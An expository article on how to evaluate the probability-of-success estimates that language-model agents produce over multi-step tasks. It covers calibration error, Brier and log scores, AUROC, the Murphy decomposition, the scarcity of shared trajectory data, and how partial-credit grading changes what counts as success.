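# Measuring the quality of uncertainty estimates over long agent trajectories

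## Agent trajectories and the measures of a good probability estimate

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, usually by calling tools. It might query a database, edit a file or write to a customer, then read what comes back and act again. Because an agent can go wrong well before anyone sees a result, developers try to estimate the probability that its task will end in success, so that a person or a supervising program can decide whether to let it continue, check its work or take over. The estimate is useful only if it is accurate, and most methods for measuring its accuracy come from weather forecasting, where meteorologists have scored stated probabilities of rain since a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. The use of these methods on agents is recent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) assembled 120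 papers on the uncertainty of language models and found almost none about agents from before 2024.

### A flight change, step by step

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model. The airline part has 50 tasks, a database of 2,000 reservations, twelve tools for reading and changing the database, and a written policy that the agent must obey. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines twelve attempts at one of these tasks. A customer has a basic economy reservation for three passengers from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. The policy forbids changing the flights of a basic economy ticket, but it lets any passenger change cabin. The reference solution therefore upgrades the reservation to economy in one call, without changing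 the flights, and switches it to the nonstop in a second call.

A *step* is one action by the agent together with what the environment returns. For example, the agent asks for the reservation and the database returns it, or the agent lists the planned changes and the customer says yes, which the policy requires before any write. A *run* is one attempt at the task. Its *trajectory* is the full record, from the task description to the last step, and the *history* is the part of the trajectory that exists at a given step. At the end, a grader, in this case a program, assigns the *outcome*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, states that for a run to succeed, the database must finish in exactly the state that the reference actions produce, and the agent must have told the customer every fact that the task requires.

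GPT-5 succeeded in one of its four runs on this task, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 failed in all of theirs. In one of the failed GPT-5 runs, the agent made both calls correctly but also updated the passenger details, so the database no longer matched the expected state. Cao objects that the policy can be read in more than one way, which is a problem with the success criterion and needs separate treatment. Because the same model can succeed or fail on the same task, it is natural to ask for a probability of success.

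### Where a confidence comes from and what it refers to

Researchers obtain confidence estimates for agents in five main ways. They can ask a model to state one in words, as Kaddour, Patel and colleagues did with coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They can compute one from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (word fragments) it wrote, which is one of the approaches that Bouchard and Chauhan compared in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026). They can run the agent repeatedly on one task and count how often the answers agree, as in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). They can train a small classifier on the model's activations, the values inside the network as it chooses actions, as Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla did in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026). Or they can train a separate model on features of past trajectories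 with known outcomes, as Zhang, Xiong and Wu did in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026).

What the number refers to matters more for testing it than where it came from. *Step confidence* is the stated probability that the current step is right, for instance that upgrading the cabin is the correct call to make now. The *running forecast* is the probability that the whole run will succeed, stated anew at each step:

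cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

where Y is the outcome and hₜ the history at step t. An agent could reasonably put 0.95 on the cabin upgrade and 0.4 on the run, since plenty can still go wrong before the last write to the database. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues for the running forecast as the proper target, on the ground that long tasks have many valid paths, so that the correctness of a single step has no clear meaning while the outcome does.

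The remaining option is a *single confidence given at the end of a run*. It can help someone decide whether to accept finished work, but it comes too late to stop a bad database write. Bouchard and Chauhan, whose scores all use complete trajectories, say their results do not establish whether acting on such scores during a run would prevent harm.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

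A forecast is calibrated if, among all the runs that receive probability p, a share p succeed:

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p the forecaster uses.

The crudest check is the signed gap, which is the mean forecast minus the success rate. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review code changes from its own model family on 100 tasks, it predicted 73% success on average and the true rate was 35%, a gap of +0.38. Forecasts with a gap of zero can still be poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on hard tasks can cancel underconfidence on easy ones.

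The expected calibration error (ECE) removes most of that cancellation. One sorts the n forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the mean forecast in each bin with the success rate there:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | success rateₘ − mean forecastₘ |

with nₘ the number of forecasts in bin m. ECE rises with overconfidence or underconfidence anywhere on the scale, and its units are easy to read: 0.10 means that forecasts miss the observed frequency by ten percentage points on average. It depends on the number of bins and, with few runs, on chance.

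A forecaster can also get a low ECE without distinguishing successes from failures. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier which ignores its input and always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of success, can reach an ECE of zero. The problem is worse for very capable agents, because a forecaster that is highly confident about everything will then look calibrated, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, recorded a 96.5% success rate for the model Kimi-K2.5 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. A forecaster that assigned a probability of 0.965 to each of those runs would have had an ECE of zero without reading any of the trajectories.

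Honest forecasting can make ECE worse. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a case where always forecasting 0.5 gives an expected error that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, while reporting the true probabilities gives an expected error of at least 1/3. For example, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no two are alike, each honest forecast p is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. The expected distance between them is 2p(1 − p), which averages to 1/3. Coarse bins reduce the effect because they pool neighbouring forecasts.

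The population version of ECE, which assumes unlimited data and uses no bins, has a related oddity. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) considers a forecaster who says 0.5 for two cases, a, which always fails, and b, which always succeeds, and is perfectly calibrated. Changing the forecasts to 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b moves each one closer to the actual outcome but raises ECE from 0 to 0.499.

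### Scores that are best for an honest forecaster

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose the true probability of success, given the history, is p, and the forecaster states c. The expected squared penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = p, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*. The absolute difference is not strictly proper. Its expected penalty is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which is linear in c, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 does best by stating 1.

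The log score is strictly proper too:

LS = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ) ]

The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. If a run fails after a forecast of 0.9, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the log penalty is 2.3; after a forecast of 0.99, they are 0.98 and 4.6. A forecast of exactly 1 that fails has an infinite log penalty. This is a practical problem with agents because some models do produce such forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, against a success rate of 22%. An evaluator who uses the log score must therefore cap the forecasts, and the cap affects the result.

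Both scores respond to miscalibration and to a lack of information, so the total score alone doesn't show which of the two caused a poor result.

### Ranking the runs

Discrimination is the ability of an estimate to separate runs that succeed from runs that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure:

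AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0), with ties counting one half.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every forecast leaves it unchanged, and it cannot detect overconfidence. It therefore also works for scores that are not probabilities of success, such as token probabilities or agreement rates. These scores need to be checked because they may not track success. *GraphACM* (2026) compared how consistently agents act across repeated runs with how often they succeed. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.83 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, but only 0.25 to 0.40 on the simulated shop WebShop, where agents acted very consistently on some tasks but never solved them.

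A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. This happened in 91 of the 240 combinations of token-probability score, model and task set that Bouchard and Chauhan tried, and in 21 of those the whole confidence interval was below 0.5.

The risk-coverage curve puts a ranking to work. One accepts only the runs with confidence at or above a threshold γ and records two numbers:

coverage(γ) = share of all runs with c ≥ γ

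risk(γ) = failure rate among those runs

Raising γ lowers coverage and, if the ranking is useful, also lowers risk. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that, with ten runs per task, risk fell steadily as the required agreement rose. Like AUROC, the risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the estimates, so it does not show whether a stated probability of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% success rate. Lin and colleagues raise another objection, specific to agents, that the curve assumes declining does no harm. An agent that stops after the cabin upgrade but before the flight change leaves the customer with a new cabin on the old flights.

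### A worked example

Suppose half of a large set of runs receive a forecast of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, and that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second succeed. The overall success rate is 0.6. The average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the second, so the Brier score is 0.15. A forecaster who gives 0.6 for every run is also perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

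ECE is zero for both. The difference appears once the Brier score is split into three terms, a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes it with variances, F being the forecast:

BS = E[(F − E[Y | F])²] − Var(E[Y | F]) + Var(Y)

The first term is *reliability*, the squared miscalibration, and lower values are better despite the name. The second is *resolution*, the spread of the actual success rates across different forecasts, which lowers the score. The third is the base-rate *uncertainty*, which depends on the tasks and the agent, so no forecaster can change it. In the example, uncertainty is 0.24 and reliability is 0. The two groups' success rates are 0.3 above and below the mean, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. The constant forecast has no resolution,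 so its score is 0.24.

A third forecaster is worth adding, one who sorts the runs into the same two groups but says 0.99 and 0.8.

| Forecast | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Log | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| always 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.279 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The overconfident forecaster ranks runs as well as the good one but scores worse than the constant. Whether that makes it the worse choice depends on the use. It is as good as the best forecaster in the table for picking the safest half of the runs, with a failure rate of 10% against 40% for the constant. But it is dangerous to rely on when weighing a 30% chance of success against the cost of a failed booking. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful when its resolution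 exceeds its reliability term, which is the same as scoring better than a constant forecast of the base rate.

Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score, including the log score, splits in this way. He also pointed out that when forecasts are miscalibrated, a better-informed one can score worse than a less informed one, which is a good reason to publish the terms as well as their sum.

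Near-constant forecasts occur with real agents. Mammen and colleagues fitted a calibrated confidence score to the token probabilities of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, of which the agent solved 35.6%. The score had an ECE of only 0.002, but its AUROC of 0.52 was barely better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.230, while always forecasting the base rate would give 0.356 × 0.644 = 0.229. ECE ranks this score above their classifier on internal activations, which had an ECE of 0.040 but was far better at predicting success, with an AUROC of 0.784 and a Brier score of 0.179.

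The same results show why Brier scores from different task sets cannot be compared directly. DeepSeek solved 22.5% of the command-line tasks, and its token-probability confidence had a Brier score of 0.175 but no skill, with an AUROC of 0.482. A larger Qwen model solved about half of the Python tasks, and its activation classifier had a worse Brier score of 0.216 despite an AUROC of 0.711. The uncertainty terms, which depend only on the success rates, are 0.174 and 0.250, and only the difference between a Brier score and its uncertainty term reflects the forecaster's skill.

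Miscalibration is the easier fault to repair. Given some runs with known outcomes, one can fit a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed ones, for example turning forecasts of 0.99 and 0.8 into 0.9 and 0.3. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work and reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. An increasing curve keeps the forecasts in the same order and adds no information about which runs succeed, so AUROC stayed at 0.58. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction. On the science questions of GPQA, it cut the ECE of a token-probability score from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610.

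### From one answer to a trajectory

All of these formulas assume that each forecast has its own outcome, as in a question-answering test. A running forecast over a twenty-step run produces twenty forecasts but only one outcome, so all twenty are scored against the same 1 or 0. Fifty such runs give a thousand forecast-outcome pairs but at most fifty independent results. Hathidara notes that confidence intervals that treat steps as separate observations therefore understate the uncertainty, and for live runs resamples whole tasks instead. How to score the whole sequence of forecasts from one run is a separate question.

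Trajectories also differ in length, so a calibration score depends on whether it averages over runs or over steps. If fifty runs succeed after ten steps each and fifty fail after thirty, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when each run counts once. When the steps are pooled, only 500 of the 2,000 forecasts (25%) belong to successful runs, so the same forecast has an ECE of 0.25. Lin and colleagues avoid pooling by requiring calibration separately at each checkpoint, among the runs that reach it.

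Labelling trajectories also takes more work than labelling answers to factual questions, which can sometimes be checked by comparing two strings. Each labelled trajectory requires a complete run, with its model calls and tool use, and often a human judgement at the end. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the grader instead, and it agreed with human experts on 90 to 95% of the runs they checked, so the labels contain some error. Because labelling takes so much work, samples are usually small. Kaddour and colleagues had 100 tasks, some taking about fifteen minutes to run, and the 95% interval around the AUROC of 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

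## What has been tested so far and which data are missing

An uncertainty method for agents can reasonably count as validated once researchers have tested it on trajectories not used to build it, covering more than one kind of task and including enough successes and failures to measure its accuracy. It should also beat a trivial forecast, such as the base rate or a prediction based on the number of steps taken. Few methods come close to meeting these criteria. Most of the research is less than two years old, and most groups have generated their own trajectories with their own choice of models and tasks, so a typical published figure comes from runs on which no other group has tested its own method.

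### A young literature

Lin and colleagues searched five publication databases to assemble their 120 core papers. Two people classified every paper independently, and a third settled disagreements. The set includes older work on single answers and several surveys, so fewer than 120 of the papers are about agents. A distinct cluster of agent papers appears in 2025, and their number grows quickly in 2026. No measure of forecast quality over a whole trajectory is yet as established as ECE is for single answers.

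The survey covers benchmarks for uncertainty in agents, but each addresses a small part of the problem. URAG measures how document retrieval changes a model's uncertainty, but its trajectories are too short to test control over long tasks. MIRAGE-Bench traces hallucinations to components of the agent but does not test whether a confidence score predicts the failure in advance. Another study examines delayed feedback in a single financial domain. Lin and colleagues found no released dataset in their corpus that contains trajectories from several domains, collected under one protocol, and could be used to compare different methods.

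They ran into this problem themselves when they tried out an evaluation protocol on their own trajectories. They left out Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the trained estimator from Zhang and colleagues, because rebuilding it for new tasks would have tested their reconstruction rather than the method. Mammen and colleagues did rebuild it as a baseline and obtained AUROCs between 0.575 and 0.800. Without shared trajectories, it is hard to say how much of that spread comes from the method, the tasks or the rebuilding.

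### Outcomes, step labels and the rest of the record

Many benchmark developers publish each model's success rate but no trajectories. A success rate determines only the base-rate uncertainty term of the Brier score, since testing a forecast requires knowing which runs succeeded. A list of outcomes by task is somewhat more useful, because researchers can use it to test forecasts made from the task description before the run starts.

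A full trajectory with its outcome is much more useful. An evaluator can show a forecaster the history up to step 5, ask for the probability of success and compare the answer with the known outcome, then do the same at step 10. As Lin and colleagues point out, scoring running forecasts requires only final outcomes, so nobody has to decide whether step 5 was right.

Step labels are needed for two other purposes, checking the calibration of step confidence and locating errors. In the GPT-5 run that failed on the flight change because of an unnecessary passenger update, the outcome of 0 is enough to penalise a running forecast of 0.9. But it does not show that the passenger update was the mistake, or whether the agent was right to assign 0.95 confidence to the cabin upgrade.

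Few benchmarks label individual steps. Oh and colleagues sorted 44 benchmarks for agents and multi-turn interaction by how finely they evaluate, and found only four with an annotation for every turn. Benchmarks that evaluate only the end of the trajectory outnumber those that check intermediate milestones by about three to one. Step labels are scarce mostly for practical reasons. A trajectory can exceed a hundred steps, a person may need a couple of hours just to understand the policy that governs the task, and many researchers cannot afford to have a frontier model label long runs instead. This scarcity hinders work on step confidence, but it does not explain why running forecasts have had so few tests. The other forty benchmarks already produce the labels needed to test those forecasts, but outsiders lack the trajectories.

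Some methods need more than a complete transcript. Transcripts often lack token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write each action as plain text because the usual tool-calling interfaces did not expose comparable probabilities across models. Mammen and colleagues fed stored trajectories through the model a second time to recover its activations, and dropped the runs for which this failed. Measuring agreement between attempts requires running each task several times. The agent's own running forecast is probably the hardest to add afterwards, because asking for it mid-run adds text to the history the agent then acts on.

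Some partial releases exist. Lin and colleagues published the traces of their experiments, which they describe as an illustration and not a benchmark. Oh and colleagues posted online artefacts from their work on τ²-bench.

### Asking a model for its chances

The most detailed record of stated forecasts so far comes from software tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a reported issue by editing a code repository. They allowed 70 tool calls per task, which rarely limited the agent. After every call they asked the agent how likely it was to resolve the issue with the calls it had left, and they asked once more after submission. They told the agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task. They ran ten configurations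 of OpenAI and Claude models, some of which differed only in how much the model could reason before answering.

All ten configurations were overconfident. Most did not forecast better as the agents became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident during the run, while its AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks that they went on to solve, which separated successes from failures, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Models with more reasoning did no better than those without.

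Two details of the design limit what we can conclude from these curves. When an agent submitted early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to all later steps, so the AUROC at step 50 mixes current forecasts with old ones from finished runs. They also told the agent, in each forecast request, how many of the 70 calls it had used. Some of the OpenAI models' improvement may therefore come from information about how long a run had lasted, but we can't tell without a step-count baseline.

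The same paper tests whether models' forecasts guide their decisions, though on single-step Python problems. Each model was offered sequences of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model could solve half of the problems. Models accepted or declined in line with their stated probabilities, so their excessive optimism led them to accept contracts that lost money. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers and began to make a profit, although its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

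Kaddour and colleagues had a second instance of the agent's model, with read-only access to the repository, estimate the agent's chance of success before the run, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and after seeing the finished code change. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which the three models succeeded 22% to 35% of the time.

| Model | AUROC before the run | AUROC after the run | AUROC after a search for bugs | Brier score after a search for bugs | Brier score of a constant forecast |
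|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the run ranked the tasks slightly better than forecasts made with the finished code in view. Seeing a plausible-looking change may have made the forecaster overconfident, but the differences are well within chance. For Claude, the 95% intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Of these three kinds of forecast, the one made after a search for bugs had the lowest ECE and Brier score for every model. A constant forecast equal to the model's own success rate p would still have had a lower Brier score each time (p(1 − p), last column). This comparison is unfair because the forecaster did not know the success rate, but it shows how far these raw probabilities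 are from being usable.

### Comparing methods on the same runs

Bouchard and Chauhan came closer to a fair comparison because they applied three families of methods to the same runs: token probabilities, agreement among repeated runs, and the model's own assessment of its transcript. They used five models and 478 tasks, of which 200 came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, and the rest from the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench. For each task, they scored one run and used three more to measure agreement.

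They then took the best AUROC that each type of score reached for each model and task set, and averaged these values by type. The average was 0.705 for agreement between the actions in different runs, 0.691 for self-assessment, 0.686 for agreement on the final result as judged by another language model, 0.628 for token probabilities, and 0.603 for agreement between closing messages. Picking the best variant after seeing the results inflates the average for types with many variants. The main comparison included at least twelve token-probability scores but only one score for judged agreement, so the real gap between those two types is probably wider than the gap between their averages.

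The order at the top is much less certain. The 95% interval typically extended 0.10 to either side of the AUROC in the 12 combinations of model and task set with at least 20 runs of the rarer outcome, and 0.17 in the other eight. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.44, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.61).

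Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked the τ²-bench runs by number of turns alone, treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed. The AUROC averaged about 0.66 over the fifteen combinations. Judged agreement, which requires three extra runs and a judge, averaged 0.68. They did not combine the two, so their results don't show how much agreement adds to run length.

Another comparison on shared runs also favored methods that use activations. Mammen and colleagues tested three small open coding models on three task sets from InterCode, which cover shell commands, database queries and Python functions, with at most ten turns per run. One activation method averages the model's activations at the end of each action, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to the outcomes. The other uses 28 measurements of how the activations change during a run. In all nine combinations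 of model and task set, one of these two methods had the best AUROC (from 0.704 to 0.842) and the best Brier score. The averaging method was best in eight. In the ninth, DeepSeek on shell commands, it fell behind the rebuilt baseline, and the other method led with 0.727 against 0.698. Only about 45 of those runs succeeded and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so that lead could easily be chance. The activation methods had the best ECE in only three combinations.

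However, Mammen and colleagues compared the probe only with a token-probability score and the rebuilt Holistic Trajectory Calibration, not with stated confidence or step count. They trained each probe on four fifths of the tasks in a set and tested it on the remaining fifth, so the results apply to tasks much like those in training. They propose the probe as a monitor that could stop an agent before it executes an action, but its input is averaged over all the actions in a run. They did not test how well it works after two or three actions.

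### The four studies side by side

| Study | Models | Tasks | Runs | Measures | Left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, multi-step experiment | Ten OpenAI and Claude configurations | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 4,990 | AUROC, mean forecast against success rate | Step count, which the agent could see; effect of repeated questions on the run |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 300 | AUROC, ECE, Brier, signed gap | Step count; task difficulty |
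| Bouchard and Chauhan | Five, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3 | 478 from BFCL and τ²-bench | 2,390 scored, about 7,170 for agreement | AUROC, ECE, risk-coverage | Run length, reported only separately; mistakes by the simulated customer |
| Mammen and colleagues | Three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 2,185 from InterCode | About 6,500 | AUROC, ECE, Brier | Step count; similarity of training and test tasks |

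The data do not show that activations are the best source of confidence, although their average AUROC is about 0.77, compared with 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.60 for forecasts before a coding run. The four studies have no model or task set in common, and AUROC depends heavily on both. In Bouchard and Chauhan's results, asking Qwen2.5-7B the same self-assessment question gave an AUROC of 0.82 on BFCL and 0.23 on the airline tasks. Only ten airline runs succeeded, so the second figure is imprecise, but the gap is larger than any difference between the studies. AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If a set contains many trivial and many impossible tasks, a method can reach a high AUROC just by telling them apart, and it will score lower on uniformly hard tasks even if it assesses trajectories equally well.

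The methods also used very different information. A forecast before the run uses only the task and the repository. Self-assessment uses a nearly complete transcript, and agreement uses three further attempts at the same task. The probe on database queries was trained on the outcomes of about 800 other queries, whereas the models in the two software studies stated their probabilities without such training. Outcome labels can nearly eliminate miscalibration, as they did when Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews.

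Studies disagree on whether agents grow more or less confident during a run. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as a run went on. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the mean forecast of success for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.58 a quarter of the way through to 0.17 at three quarters, below the true success rate of 0.27. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues had the agent judge its own run and measured progress in tool calls. Kaddour and colleagues had a second instance read the partial record, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, and measured progress as a fraction of the finished run. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

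Better agents will make small test sets even less informative because they fail less often. In tests by Oh and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 failed only four of 114 runs on the telecom tasks. The uncertainty of its token choices predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.468 on the retail tasks, where it failed 63 times. Each telecom failure accounts for a quarter of the AUROC, so a single unusual failure can move it by more than the differences these studies report between methods.

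Lin and colleagues put a shared set of trajectories first among the ten open problems on their research agenda. Researchers could use it to compare methods run by run and measure the differences directly, as Bouchard and Chauhan did for the airline tasks. Final outcomes would be enough to start with, if the release also included repeated attempts and, where available, token probabilities.

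## Deciding what counts as success when a task is partly completed

Evaluators have to define success before they can check a forecast of it. The airline grader recorded a 0 for the GPT-5 run that changed the flight correctly but also made the unnecessary passenger update. A grader that checked only whether the customer had the requested flight would have recorded a 1. The same 0.9 forecast of success for that run has a Brier penalty of 0.81 under the first grader and 0.01 under the second.

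A strict rule does not determine what counts as success if the task's own instructions are ambiguous. Cao found seven airline tasks where the policy supports more than one correct answer. The benchmark's developers have since revised all seven by changing the customer's instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same clause, but the agent may use a workaround in one and must refuse in the other. A forecaster who understood the policy perfectly could not tell from the policy alone which answer would be graded as correct.

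### Grading unfinished work

The simplest rule counts a run as a success only if it meets every requirement. On a long task, this gives the same score of 0 to an agent that did nothing and one that forgot a final confirmation. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, therefore adds partial credit. Each task has about 27 subgoal checks, which test parts of the final result. They do not test whether individual steps were right, which requires different labels. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged a partial score of 54.8%, so its incomplete runs received about 43% of the available credit.

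The share of checks passed and the share of tasks completed can't be worked out from each other. An agent that passed each of 27 checks independently with probability 0.95 would earn 95% of the credit but complete only 25% of the tasks. Opus 4.8's checks were clearly not independent, since if they were, a 54.8% pass rate on each would mean passing all 27 only about once in eleven million runs. Passed checks cluster in particular runs, presumably because some tasks are easy throughout and one early mistake can make many later checks fail.

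Scoring a task by the share of checks passed also lets an agent offset a serious failure with several trivial successes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-search tasks, prevents this with a tree of requirements. The lowest level consists of yes-or-no checks, and each parent combines the scores of its children, which can be critical or non-critical. If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0. Otherwise the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none. In one task the agent must find five pieces of furniture within a budget. Finding four suitable pieces earns 0.8, but going over the budget fails a critical check and reduces the score to 0.

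Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, object that this rule often gives 0 to runs that made real progress. In their example, an agent had to add an element to a diagram. It drew the element but put it in the wrong place and did not update a related chart. Their own rule averages the critical checks and subtracts a limited penalty for the others:

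score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

where C is the average score of the critical children and N that of the non-critical ones. The choice of rule can reverse the order of two runs. Suppose a task has two critical and four non-critical checks.

| Rule | Run passing 1 critical and 4 non-critical checks | Run passing 2 critical and 2 non-critical checks |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of checks | 0.83 | 0.67 |
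| Mind2Web 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| PPT-Eval | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The better rule depends on what unfinished work is worth. A person can easily finish a half-edited slide, but a customer whose cabin was changed and whose flights were not has gained very little. Gandhi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.77 between their scores and human judgements. Those judgements were the levels of completeness that annotators aimed for when making the test files, so the result supports the order of the scores but not the particular penalty of 0.3.

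Under all four rules, a score of 1 requires every check to pass, so the same runs count as complete. An evaluator who asks for the probability of full completion therefore doesn't have to choose between the rules.

### The same runs with four success rates

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work. In 25 of the 50 tasks, the agent receives no further instructions from the user after the start. Each model attempted each of these 25 tasks eight times, giving 200 runs per model. A run's score is the weighted share of criteria it met, but failing a mandatory requirement sets the score to 0. Gemini 4 Argon had a mean score of 0.513 but met every requirement in only 77 of its 200 runs. The last column shows the signed gap for a forecaster who always predicts 0.5.

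| What counts as success | Result for Gemini 4 Argon | Signed gap of a 0.5 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The main decision is correct | 72.5% | −0.225 |
| The decision is correct and the required actions are complete | 52.5% | −0.025 |
| Mean score, with partial credit | 0.513 | −0.013 |
| Every requirement is met | 38.5% | +0.115 |

The forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated against the mean score, overconfident against full passes, and badly underconfident if a correct decision counts as success. Chance cannot explain these differences because every row uses the same runs. But with only 25 tasks, each row is limited evidence about Gemini in general. The 95% interval around the full-pass rate, for example, runs from 25.5% to 52.0%.

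Changing the definition also affects some models more than others. Gemini had 95 runs with a score of 0, 28 with partial credit and 77 full passes. Claude Opus 5.5 had only four runs with partial credit, so its mean score of 0.438 is close to its full-pass rate of 42.0%. Switching from the mean score to full passes raises the signed gap by 0.13 for Gemini but only by 0.02 for Opus. The switch also changes which model looks better, because Gemini has the higher mean score and Opus has more full passes.

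A score of 0.9 means that a run passed 90% of its checks, so a check picked at random from that run would have a 90% chance of being a pass. The run's chance of full success can be very different. Gemini's 28 partly successful runs scored about 0.91 on average, and none was a full pass. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe a run whose log satisfied all nine items on a checklist, although the official test rejected the file that the agent had saved. In their comparison, the checklist score separated passes from failures with an AUROC of 0.689, against 0.619 for a model's overall judgement of the trajectory. A score like this can be a useful input to a forecast, but it must first be fitted to runs with known outcomes.

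### Scoring a forecast against a graded outcome

An evaluator who wants to use partial credit has three options, and each loses something.

One option is to convert the score into a pass or fail by setting a threshold. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an everyday task, such as planning a trip, as passed if its weighted score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. Because the outcome is then 0 or 1, the Brier score, ECE and AUROC apply unchanged. However, a run at 84% counts the same as a run at 0%, and a trivial grading disagreement can change the label of a run near the threshold. The threshold also determines the base rate, so the evaluator should fix it before seeing any forecasts.

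Another option is to forecast the expected score. If the forecaster states m and the run scores S, the expected squared error is

E[(m − S)²] = Var(S) + (m − E[S])²

which is lowest when m is the true mean. This uses all of the partial credit but discards the spread. An agent that always does half the work and an agent that does all of it half the time both deserve a forecast of 0.5, although only the second ever delivers a finished task. The squared error of that forecast is 0 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, so a low error may reflect a steady agent and not a skilled forecaster. A fair comparison is with Var(S), the error of a constant forecast at the mean.

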